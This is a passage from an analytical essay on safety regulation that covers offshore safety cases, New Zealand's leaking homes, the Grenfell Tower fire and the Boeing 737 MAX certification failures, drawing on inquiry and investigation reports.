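Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, opposed importing the safety case in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). One of her objections was that the regulator and the operator settle the contents of a safety case in secret. Even a National Academies committee studying the British regime for the US government could not read a single safety case that HSE had approved. A member of the public who lives near an oil field has little chance of finding out what level of risk the operator considers reasonable, or why.

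Defenders of keeping safety cases private argue that operators and regulators speak more frankly that way, and that workers, who face most of the danger, get a say. This is a fair answer for risks to workers, but much less convincing for oil spills, which harm people onshore who have no representative in the process. Operators or regulators could also publish the main argument of a safety case without its commercially sensitive details.

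Steinzor also thought the approach trusted operators too much. BP had years of experience with safety cases in the North Sea, and she suggested that this had contributed to the attitude to risk that led to disaster in the Gulf. Paterson disagrees, arguing that the British system is flawed but basically sound in design. BP's record suggests that a company can learn to write good safety cases under one regulator without behaving as well under another. It does not settle whether experience with safety cases contributed to BP's attitude to risk, since other companies with the same experience did not have a blowout.

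The best-known attack on safety cases as paperwork is the *Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. It examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case only the year before. The review found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft and had left many other hazards unresolved. The people involved had treated it as a formality because they assumed that the Nimrod, having flown for decades, was safe. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written by the people who operate the equipment, and proposed calling them "risk cases".

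The new name addresses a weakness in safety cases. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking once the argument seems complete. The same can happen wherever regulators or companies use safety cases, as they now do for high-rise buildings and AI models.

Offshore safety cases can also be too long. Thompson and Taylor, who work for a consultancy in Aberdeen, say that a safety case can run to 800 or 1,000 pages and that many people now see the process as box-ticking. The number of regulations grew from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015, partly because Britain had to implement the European directive that its own system had helped to inspire. HSE's specialists each want enough detail for their own subject, and one set of requirements covers room temperatures, lavatories and washbasins. These details matter to some people, but they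 do not help a worker identify what could blow up the platform.

Thompson and Taylor do not want to abolish the safety case, and they say it is widely accepted that writing one during design reduces the risk of major accidents. HSE argued in 1995 that an operator that knows specialists will probe its case has a reason to examine its platform thoroughly first. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". This benefit is probably real, but it is largest the first time an operator writes a case, and it depends on the operator doing the thinking. HSE noted in later guidance that quantified risk assessment had often required outside consultants, and urged managers to take charge of the work themselves.

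Thompson and Taylor suggest writing a full safety case for the regulator and a "light" version for the workforce. The light version would be more useful on the platform, and workers might notice where it does not match what they see. But it would not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, because shortening that aircraft's safety case would not have corrected its errors.

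## Buildings: performance codes, leaking homes and the Grenfell Tower fire

British offshore operators can choose how to make a platform safe, but they have to persuade a regulator that it is safe before they can use it. Designers of ordinary buildings in New Zealand and England gained similar freedom in the 1980s and 1990s, but the officials who approved their work had less expertise and asked fewer questions. In New Zealand, tens of thousands of new homes leaked, and many rotted. In England, a fire spread over the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people.

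### New Zealand's national code

In the 1980s, 19 New Zealand government departments administered building rules under more than 30 acts, and councils added bylaws that differed from place to place. Builders complained that the rules were expensive to follow and left little room for cheaper methods. Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) give this account in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*. The Building Industry Authority, the national regulator, had appointed them to investigate why homes were leaking. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, traces the reform of these rules back to the late 1970s and notes that Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes at around the same time.

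The Building Act 1991, which came fully into force in January 1993, introduced a single national code that set out required results. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness, or damage to building elements". A designer could comply by following an "acceptable solution", an official method that councils had to accept. Any other design was an "alternative solution", which a council could approve if it was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the building would meet the code. Owners could also hire a private certifier to do much of the checking.

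Nobody can measure whether dampness is "undue", so the moisture clause was closer to a principle than to a result standard, even though people called the code performance-based. The official method for verifying that a house's walls and windows were weathertight was nine lines long and mostly referred to a laboratory test. The guidance on structural strength was much more definite, and Hunn and colleagues report that inspectors put more of their effort into areas like structure, where they had clear criteria.

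Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, describes the regime as an unusually pure performance code, because other countries had kept more of their detailed requirements. Such a code depends on expert judgement, and Mumford considers it highly risky to adopt one without making sure that the people judging are experts. Most of New Zealand's building inspectors came from the trades, and their extensive knowledge of conventional houses did not necessarily equip them to assess a new type of wall.

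### How the walls rotted

In the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses with plaster finishes, balconies and no eaves became popular in New Zealand's cities. Builders covered the timber frames with monolithic cladding, which is fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene that looks like one continuous surface. The coating and the sealant in the joints were supposed to keep out all the water, an approach known as face-sealing.

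Traditional builders assumed that some water would get in. Eaves sheltered the walls, flashings (strips of waterproof material) directed water away from joints, and the wall could drain and dry. A face-sealed wall relied on its outer surface to keep water out. But rigid cladding and flexible timber move differently as they dry, warm up or are pushed by the wind, so the joints opened. Water got in through the joints or around windows with poor flashings, and it could not easily get out because there was often no cavity behind the cladding. From 1995, builders often used framing timber with no preservative, and such timber seems to decay faster when wet. Hunn and colleagues saw houses where much of the frame had rotted within two years of construction.

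No one chose this combination as a whole. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, point out that the industry adopted the style and the untreated timber at different times and for different reasons, and that gradual changes removed one line of defence after another. Even people who warned about a particular change did not fully foresee how it could contribute to a building's failure. New Zealand's approval system assessed products one by one, but the leaks came from how they fitted together. Lord Cullen saw the same weakness in Britain's offshore rules.

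### How new cladding got approved

Under the 1991 act, the manufacturer of a new product could apply to the Building Industry Authority for accreditation, which councils then had to accept. By 2002, the authority had granted only 11 accreditations, none of them for cladding. Some cladding manufacturers had applied without enough supporting evidence and then let their applications lapse. Manufacturers said the process was slow and expensive and had no commercial benefit.

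Manufacturers did not need accreditation because councils accepted "appraisals", which were easier to get. The Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ) had issued about 26 of these for cladding systems. Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific tests of whether rain could get through the finished wall. In recent certificates, BRANZ stated that a product would "meet, or contribute to meeting" the code if people designed, installed and maintained it correctly. A council could learn very little about a particular house from this, but councils rarely questioned the certificates because they lacked the resources to investigate and their lawyers advised that an appraisal should be reasonable grounds for approval.

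Hunn and colleagues concluded that it had mostly become too easy to get alternative solutions for cladding approved, although designers often complained that councils made it hard to get any alternative solution approved. Some councils assessed their staff on how quickly they issued consents. The law did not require any inspection during construction, and there was little evidence that anyone checked the flashings before the cladding covered them. After that, the council could not see a defect, and a leak might not show for years. Councils therefore could not measure the result in time, so Coglianese and Lazer's condition for a result standard was not met.

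### Whether the code was to blame

Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* reports that the responsible minister, George Hawkins, found some good news in the 2002 investigation. He said no building that complied with the code had yet been found to leak, so the problem lay mainly in determining when buildings complied. A column in the trade magazine Building Today defends the code in the same way. It adds that the official recipes were meant only for simple buildings, and that the original cladding recipe nominally covered three types of wall.

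This is true almost by definition, because the code required walls to keep out damaging water, so any wall that let it in had broken the code. By that reasoning, no number of leaking homes could count against the code. A more useful test is whether the code helped councils predict which walls would leak, and it did not do so for cladding.

Better evidence on the other side comes from Hunn and colleagues, who found that large housebuilding companies using tried and tested designs generally avoided these leaks, although they built under the same act. So the act alone did not make houses leak. The leaks occurred mainly where developers and designers used the new freedom, but the reform was meant to encourage them to use it.

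### How many homes, and at what cost

The first estimates were far too low. Hunn and colleagues assumed that half of the apartments with monolithic cladding would each need NZ$20,000 of repairs. With 1,200 to 2,400 such apartments built each year, this came to NZ$12 million to NZ$24 million a year, or up to NZ$240 million for a decade. Some people in the industry told them that even this was an exaggeration.

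The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers made the most thorough estimate for the government in 2009. Layton reports that it put the number of affected homes built between 1992 and 2008 at 22,000 to 89,000. The firm's consensus forecast was 42,000 homes and a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about NZ$270,000 per home. An expert panel that included homeowners' representatives preferred 89,000 homes and almost NZ$23 billion, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*, though PricewaterhouseCoopers called that "the extreme view". The wide range is understandable, since rot inside a wall is hard to find without cutting into it, and owners worried about the value of their homes had a reason not to look.

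Layton argues that NZ$11.3 billion is not the net cost of the reform. In 1991 prices it is NZ$5.6 billion, and an economist would discount it further because much of the cost came years later. The reform may also have had benefits. Zuccollo and Hensen report Layton's final figure as about NZ$1.4 billion, which a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset. This break-even calculation does not show that the gain occurred.

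It also matters who pays for leaks, because a builder who expects to pay has a reason to prevent them even if the council checks nothing. In New Zealand, developers could liquidate their companies after finishing a project, and many had disappeared by the time owners found the rot. Courts could make any one negligent party pay the others' shares, so councils, which can raise local taxes, ended up paying much of the cost. The government later offered a scheme in which it and the council each paid a quarter of the approved repair costs and the owner paid the remaining half. Zuccollo and Hensen worry that rescues like this encourage people to take risks. They may be right, but the system had already failed to deter the people who took the original risks.

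### Vancouver's leaking condominiums

The Mediterranean style came from a drier climate. New Zealand gets more rain, and much of the heavy rain comes with wind that drives it into cracks and joints, so a house without eaves is more likely to get wet walls in Auckland than in southern Spain. The cladding products also came from abroad, often from suppliers new to the New Zealand market.

Vancouver, on Canada's rainy Pacific coast, had a very similar crisis first. According to figures that Hunn and colleagues cite, builders put up 800 condominium complexes of three or four storeys there between 1980 and 1995, and more than half of them leaked. About 50,000 homes were affected. Repairs cost C$35,000 to C$40,000 for a home worth about C$150,000, and the builders' warranty scheme collapsed. The city revised its guidelines, but that failed, and in January 1996 it suspended most use of one face-sealed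 system, in which a thin coating covers insulation boards. A Canadian guide published in 1999 explained that walls on that coast get very wet and dry slowly, so they need a way to drain.

The comparison supports the view that climate mattered, but it was not the only cause. Houses with this cladding also leaked in North Carolina, which has a different climate from Vancouver's and began requiring internal drainage in 1997. Most new buildings in New Zealand stayed dry in the same rain. The share of the damage caused by the imported designs cannot be determined, because the leaking houses usually combined several faults, such as missing eaves, poor flashings, no cavity and untreated timber.

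The same kinds of wall failed in Vancouver, even though Canada's national model code was still largely prescriptive in the 1990s. This also weakens the case for blaming New Zealand's switch to a performance code. Fixed rules evidently did not protect buyers when the rules did not deal with drainage.

New Zealand could have learned from Vancouver, which had been trying to deal with its leaks since 1993, two years before untreated framing became common in New Zealand. But BRANZ did not set up an industry group on the problem until 2001, and Hunn and colleagues describe a reluctance to believe that local products or practices could be seriously inadequate. The designs and products reached New Zealand well before the warnings about them had much effect. Councils and builders within the country also could not easily learn from each other's mistakes, because most legal claims ended in settlements,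 which were often confidential.

### What New Zealand tightened

Hunn and colleagues thought the 1991 act was fundamentally sound but relied too much on market forces. They recommended more prescriptive recipes for durability and moisture, and excluding face-sealed cladding from those recipes in high-risk areas.

The government largely took this approach. It brought back preservative treatment for most framing timber, and the revised recipe for cladding now scores each wall for features such as wind exposure, height, narrow eaves and complicated junctions. Walls with high scores need a drained cavity behind the cladding. The rule is fixed, but it is detailed enough to distinguish a sheltered bungalow from an exposed block with balconies.

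The Building Act 2004 also changed who could approve buildings. Councils now have to pass an assessment of their skills, resources and procedures. When Layton wrote, 69 councils had passed and no private organisation had. Designers could still propose other solutions. Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the new regime as more conservative but still performance-based.

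Zuccollo and Hensen warn that tighter rules may discourage useful innovation. There is also some doubt about how well these rules have worked, because BRANZ's *Industry perceptions* (2020) reports that several studies had found leaks in houses less than ten years old. Leaks may still be less common than before, and they should do less damage to a wall with a cavity and treated timber. But people in the industry told BRANZ that leaks were caused by how the industry operates, which a better specification for walls would not change.

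### England's fire requirement and the ways to meet it

England replaced most of its detailed building rules with short functional requirements in 1985. External walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. Government guidance, called Approved Document B, describes ways to achieve this. Designers do not have to follow it, and following it does not guarantee that a building is lawful.

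Grenfell Tower's owner, the local council, added cladding during a refurbishment that finished in 2016. At that time, the guidance gave designers two main routes to compliance for a building over 18 metres. They could choose suitable components, which meant an outer surface with a rating such as "Class 0" and insulation of limited combustibility. Or they could have a laboratory build a large section of the complete wall and light a fire at its base. Industry guidance added two more routes, a fire engineer's analysis of the whole building and a "desktop study", in which a specialist used tests on other walls to predict how an untested one would perform.

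A desktop study transfers fire test results from one wall to another, which is risky because small differences between walls can greatly affect how they perform in a fire. Arconic made Grenfell's cladding panels, which builders could either rivet flat or fold into box shapes called cassettes. In fire tests in the 2000s, cassettes, the form used at Grenfell, performed far worse than the riveted version of the same panel.

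Class 0 was also a poor guide to how a wall would burn. The rating was based on small-scale tests that mainly measured how a surface reacted to heat and flame. Grenfell's panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The metal could protect the plastic in a small test but not in a large fire.

### The findings of the Grenfell inquiry

On 14 June 2017, a fire started in a fridge-freezer on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower. It reached the cladding and climbed to the top of the building in under half an hour. A public inquiry under Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024.

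The inquiry found that the government had known for years that its guidance might allow dangerous cladding. In 2001, researchers working for the government tested a full-scale wall with the same general type of panel. The panel met Class 0, but the fire spread so violently that they had to stop the test within minutes. The government neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. In 2013, a coroner investigating six deaths in another London tower asked for a review of Approved Document B, which officials had not completed when Grenfell burned.

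Manufacturers had exploited the weak system. The inquiry accused the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation of "systematic dishonesty". Arconic concealed how badly its cassettes burned. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a full-scale test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that it then left out of its description of the wall. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, relied for years on a 2005 test of a product whose composition it had since changed. The marketing made these products seem well supported by evidence that was actually about different walls or a different product.

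Most of the organisations that should have caught this did not. The inquiry criticised the laboratory that ran the full-scale tests and certification bodies that issued misleading certificates. The council's building control department approved the refurbishment without properly checking that the wall complied. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding contractor each tended to assume somebody else was responsible for fire safety. Layton reports a similar confusion from New Zealand in 2009, when many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job and many builders thought it was the council's.

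### A vague requirement or a false rulebook

The inquiry concluded in 2019 that the wall at Grenfell did not meet the requirement, and no reasonable reading of "adequately" covers a wall that carries fire up 20 storeys. The vagueness of the word is therefore a poor explanation for the fire. It is a real weakness in borderline cases, because it gives designers no number to aim for and leaves room for manufacturers to argue that almost anything is adequate.

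The final report gives considerable support to the other explanation, that people treated the guidance as a fixed rulebook. Many in the industry regarded Approved Document B as a definitive statement of what the law required, so a Class 0 certificate seemed to show compliance and nobody had to ask how the wall would burn. The inquiry recommended that every section of the guidance carry a warning that following it may not be enough to comply with the law.

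Not everyone followed the rules, though, so the fire cannot be blamed on the rules alone. Grenfell's insulation was combustible, so the wall did not satisfy the component route, and nobody had tested the complete wall. But even a careful reader could struggle with the guidance. After the fire, the government argued that it already excluded the plastic core as a "filler material", an interpretation that surprised much of the industry.

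The second explanation is therefore better, but it omits that nobody competent was checking. A clearer requirement would have helped an official who wanted to challenge the design, but it would have made little difference in a department that did not examine the wall. New Zealand's guidance on cladding was too thin and England's was long and misleading, and officials in both countries relied on a certificate for a product when they should have assessed the wall.

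### A ban and a safety case

In May 2018, a government-commissioned review by Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, proposed safety cases for high-rise housing. She wanted the people responsible for a building to think about its risks and did not recommend a ban on combustible cladding. Ministers introduced one anyway. Since December 2018, the materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres have had to meet one of the top two European classes for reaction to fire, with exceptions for items such as seals and window frames. The ban also covers other buildings where people sleep, such as hospitals, and new cladding on existing blocks. In 2022, the government prohibited panels with the type of core used at Grenfell on new buildings of any height.

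The ban is a sensible use of a fixed rule. The hazard is well understood, safer materials are available, and an inspector can check a product's class much more easily than an engineer's prediction. The ban does not cover the many other hazards that can make a tower fire deadly, such as faulty fire doors or a blocked staircase. These vary between buildings and change as residents and contractors make alterations.

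The Building Safety Act 2022 deals with these risks through a process standard. The standard covers occupied residential buildings that are at least 18 metres high or have at least seven storeys. An "accountable person", usually the landlord or a management company, must assess the risks of fire spread and structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them, and describe the assessment and the steps in a safety case report. The Building Safety Regulator, which the government originally placed inside HSE, examines the report when it assesses the building.

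The safety case has moved from oil platforms to blocks of flats, but very different organisations write it. An oil company employs engineers who know the platform and can order changes to it. The accountable person for a block of flats may be a small company run by its residents, with no fire engineer and incomplete drawings of a building from the 1960s. Landlords must have a plan for involving residents, who can notice a broken fire door as well as anyone but lack the training and daily contact with the safety system that offshore workers have. Landlords may buy a standard document from a consultant, so the regulator will need to be able to recognise one.

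The height limit is also rather arbitrary. A fire in a slightly shorter block of flats full of elderly people could be more dangerous than one in a taller block whose residents can all use the stairs. The inquiry called for a review of the definition because height alone is a poor measure of risk.

### The regulator's backlog

England has roughly 12,500 occupied buildings in the scheme, and the regulator planned to assess them over about five years, which is about 2,500 a year, or ten every working day. By comparison, HSE's offshore division oversaw only a few hundred installations.

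The regulator must also approve the design of every new high-rise before construction starts and check the finished building before anyone moves in. It took on this work in October 2023, aiming to decide on designs for new buildings within 12 weeks and on most work to existing ones within eight. By 2025, many applications for new buildings took well over six months. Developers blamed unclear guidance and a shortage of specialists, while the regulator said that many applications did not show how the building would comply. Both explanations are plausible, since the regulator was new and understaffed, and the industry was used to getting vague drawings approved easily. The delays also held up safety work, because landlords needed approval to replace dangerous cladding.

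In June 2025, the government announced new leadership and more staff for the regulator, along with a faster process for new buildings that brought more technical expertise in-house. That December, a House of Lords committee criticised the delays and called for a simpler process for minor works. In January 2026, the regulator left HSE and became a separate body. Ministers described this as a step towards the single construction regulator the inquiry had recommended.

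Having more specialists should make the decisions faster and better. Pressure for speed alone could make them worse, as it did in the New Zealand councils that judged staff by how quickly they issued consents.

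## Aircraft: the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners get far closer scrutiny than buildings, from specialists who study a design for years before it carries passengers. Even so, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false sensor reading triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had approved the aircraft without properly understanding this software.

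### How an airliner gets approved

Before airlines can fly a new design, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of that design. To get one, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft meets a long list of airworthiness rules, some of them very specific. For example, one rule covers trim, the setting that holds the nose at a steady angle. The aircraft must stay controllable after the trim has moved the wrong way for three seconds.

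Rules like this cannot cover every way in which a complicated system might fail, so the manufacturer also carries out a system safety assessment, which is a process standard. Its engineers list the possible failures, judge how serious each would be, and show that the worse ones are suitably rare. These are the usual limits:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
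|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Less control over the aircraft, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps some deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion, and no single fault may cause it |

The FAA delegates some of this checking. American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had certified the MAX's flight controls. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), most countries' aviation authorities delegate in some form.

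A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft can often amend the old type certificate instead of applying for a new one. Only the changed parts and the areas they affect then have to meet the latest rules. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967.

The system had a good record overall. JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

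### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing addressed this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. It moved the stabiliser automatically when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, exceeded a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings, so one faulty sensor could activate it.

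Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. Flight tests then showed that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, and the aviation site AirInsight reports that it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

This change made the pilots' reactions much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, a false activation under the original limit would stop by itself after about two seconds. Under the new limit, it would continue for about nine seconds unless the pilots intervened, and then start again.

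### Three flights

The day before the Indonesian crash, a Lion Air mechanic fitted the aircraft with a refurbished sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening. He told the crew to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention the switches.

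The next crew therefore did not know what had worked. On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the final few activations, when they did not fully reverse the movement. All 189 people on board died.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. This crew did use the cutout switches, an important part of the correct procedure, but the stabiliser was already in a nose-down position. Without the motor, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand, which gets harder as the aircraft flies faster and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. The flight data suggest that someone turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

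### How the safety assessment fell behind

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. AirInsight explains that Boeing therefore did not have to do the two most rigorous kinds of analysis. One traces the effects of each possible fault, and the other works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, MCAS could not have depended on a single sensor.

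The rating assumed that pilots would quickly notice the problem and correct it. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), notes that the tests moved the stabiliser without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the controls get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not experience the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed, or the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

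Accounts differ on whether the tests covered the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing told the NTSB that they included MCAS moving the stabiliser as far as it could. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found no test of the full movement. The accounts may differ because Boeing meant the limit that applied at the time of the test.

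Boeing's pilots tried the low-speed version of MCAS in a simulator in 2016 and decided the rating should stay the same. But JATR found no documented safety analysis of any version of the software after Revision C, which worked only at high speed. Boeing introduced the low-speed function in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing's engineers had considered high speed the critical case, so they saw no need to update the assessment.

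Boeing made a similar mistake about the sensors. It had already studied what would happen if one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading, and had rated this combination catastrophic. Because no rating is worse than catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a false reading from one sensor far more dangerous, and such a reading is much more likely than two failures together.

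JATR also questioned one of Boeing's probability calculations. Boeing rated a false activation in unusual flight conditions as hazardous, so it had to show that the probability was no more than 1 in 10 million. It assumed that an aircraft would be in those conditions 1 in 1,000 of the time and multiplied this by the probability that the system would fail. The system could therefore pass with a failure probability as high as 1 in 10,000. JATR said the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and was not a standard way of showing that a system was safe enough.

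### Rules, process and oversight

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month inquiry, treats this as evidence that the regulations were flawed. Creedy quotes the Indonesian investigators as finding that the single-sensor design met all certification requirements.

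The rules for modified aircraft covered changed parts and anything those parts affected, but not the unchanged parts that a new system relied on. MCAS relied on the angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, so nobody had to reassess them. The FAA's guidance on safety assessments was also out of date. An advisory committee had proposed a new version in 2001, but the FAA did not finish updating the rule until August 2024.

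Boeing also deserves some of the blame. JATR was not sure that the aircraft complied with all the rules. For example, Boeing never checked MCAS against a rule on designing equipment that crews can use safely. Boeing also instructed its engineers to remove a hazard or design protection against it before relying on pilots to respond, but they didn't do this for MCAS. The regulations did not prevent Boeing from comparing two sensors, as it did after the crashes.

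The FAA was poorly placed to notice these problems. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing worked on delegated approvals. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the plans for showing that the MAX complied, and delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents about MCAS. Boeing's description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. JATR thought greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

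Some of the people who decided what pilots needed to learn knew even less about MCAS. Boeing removed the system from the draft crew manual in early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. More inspectors would have helped, but a regulator also needs a way to find out what a manufacturer has not told it.

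After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines in November 2018 to add instructions about false sensor readings to the flight manual. The next month, an internal analysis that Congress later made public estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. JATR members suggested that after a fatal crash, the FAA should consider accepting only 10% to 25% of the risk it normally tolerates while waiting for a repair.

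### Four seconds to respond

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a fault, so that they don't respond unrealistically fast. The guidance often allows one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. Manufacturers used these flight-test figures as a design assumption about airline pilots. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing considered easy to correct. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

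JATR found no studies that supported the figures. The three-second assumption goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer response times, even when the pilots expected something to go wrong. The test pilots knew which fault was coming, but the crews in Indonesia and Ethiopia had to work it out while dealing with several warnings at once.

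In a related criticism, the NTSB found that Boeing had not properly considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. The pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included requiring Boeing to redo its assessments with all the possible alerts, applying the same requirement to other American airliners, and developing validated methods for predicting how pilots will respond.

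The NTSB also asked the FAA to warn other regulators. Countries have deliberately made their aviation standards similar. This makes it easier for one country to accept another's approvals, but it also means that a mistaken assumption about pilots could have affected aircraft designed elsewhere.

### The dispute over foreign pilots

Some commentators put much more of the blame on the pilots. The journalist William Langewiesche argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2019 that the crews lacked basic flying skills and that rapidly growing airlines had lowered their standards. Daniel Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that it was presumptuous to claim that such accidents could not happen to pilots trained in the United States. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, said designers should not leave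 traps for pilots to overcome.

Some evidence supports Langewiesche's view. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) says that the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the others. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that inadequate pilot training was one of these factors. Hart also told the Senate Commerce Committee (2019) that JATR's work had revealed a problem with pilot training.

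Investigators disagreed about the Ethiopian crash. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands following a false sensor reading. NTSB accepted that MCAS was a cause but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. NTSB's own 2019 report cannot settle the disagreement because it does not analyse what the pilots did, as NTSB's chairman said when the agency published it.

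JATR noted that a co-pilot needs 1,500 flying hours to join a major airline in the United States, while some countries require only a commercial licence, and that Boeing's assumptions did not account for this difference. But three of the four pilots in the two crashes had far more than the American minimum. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and the Lion Air co-pilot had more than 4,200. Only the Ethiopian co-pilot, with 207 hours on 737s, was clearly inexperienced. Flying hours are also an imperfect measure of skill, since thousands of routine flights may not prepare a pilot for a rare emergency.

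American crews can also miss an alarm. After a 2005 crash caused by low cabin pressure, the FAA required 737 pilots to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude horn sounded. The horn later went off while an FAA inspector was observing a crew from a major American airline, and the pilots did not put on their masks.

Better training might well have saved one or both flights, but that does not justify Boeing's assumption, because Boeing sold the aircraft worldwide and knew that pilots' training varied. It also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience with earlier 737s, although Air Canada, for instance, bought the MAX as its first 737. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to prevent a disaster needs evidence about the pilots who will fly the aircraft.

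### Mutual recognition before and after the crashes

Aviation authorities rely heavily on mutual recognition. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft leads its certification, and other countries' authorities usually validate the certificate by examining selected issues, such as new features or differences between their rules. The United States and the European Union have a formal agreement on validating each other's certificates.

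Foreign authorities examined the MAX before the crashes. Transport Canada reviewed Boeing's methods for developing its systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft. The analysis remained an internal Boeing document, and EASA validated the aircraft anyway. Boeing had not updated the analysis for MCAS, so submitting it might not have exposed the danger, but European engineers would have had a chance to ask why it had not been updated.

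After the second crash, China was the first country to ground all its MAX aircraft, on 11 March 2019. Indonesia followed the same day, and the European Union the next day. The FAA told other authorities on 11 March that the aircraft was still airworthy, because the agency had no data linking the two crashes. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, shortly after Canada, citing new evidence of similarities. China had treated two crashes of a new model in similar circumstances as enough reason to stop flying, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause. Waiting was hard to defend, because a mistaken grounding would have done much less harm than another crash.

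AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes JATR's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-standing leadership among aviation authorities. EASA told the FAA in 2019 that it would conduct its own review of the aircraft and would not delegate approval of the design changes. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes that work.

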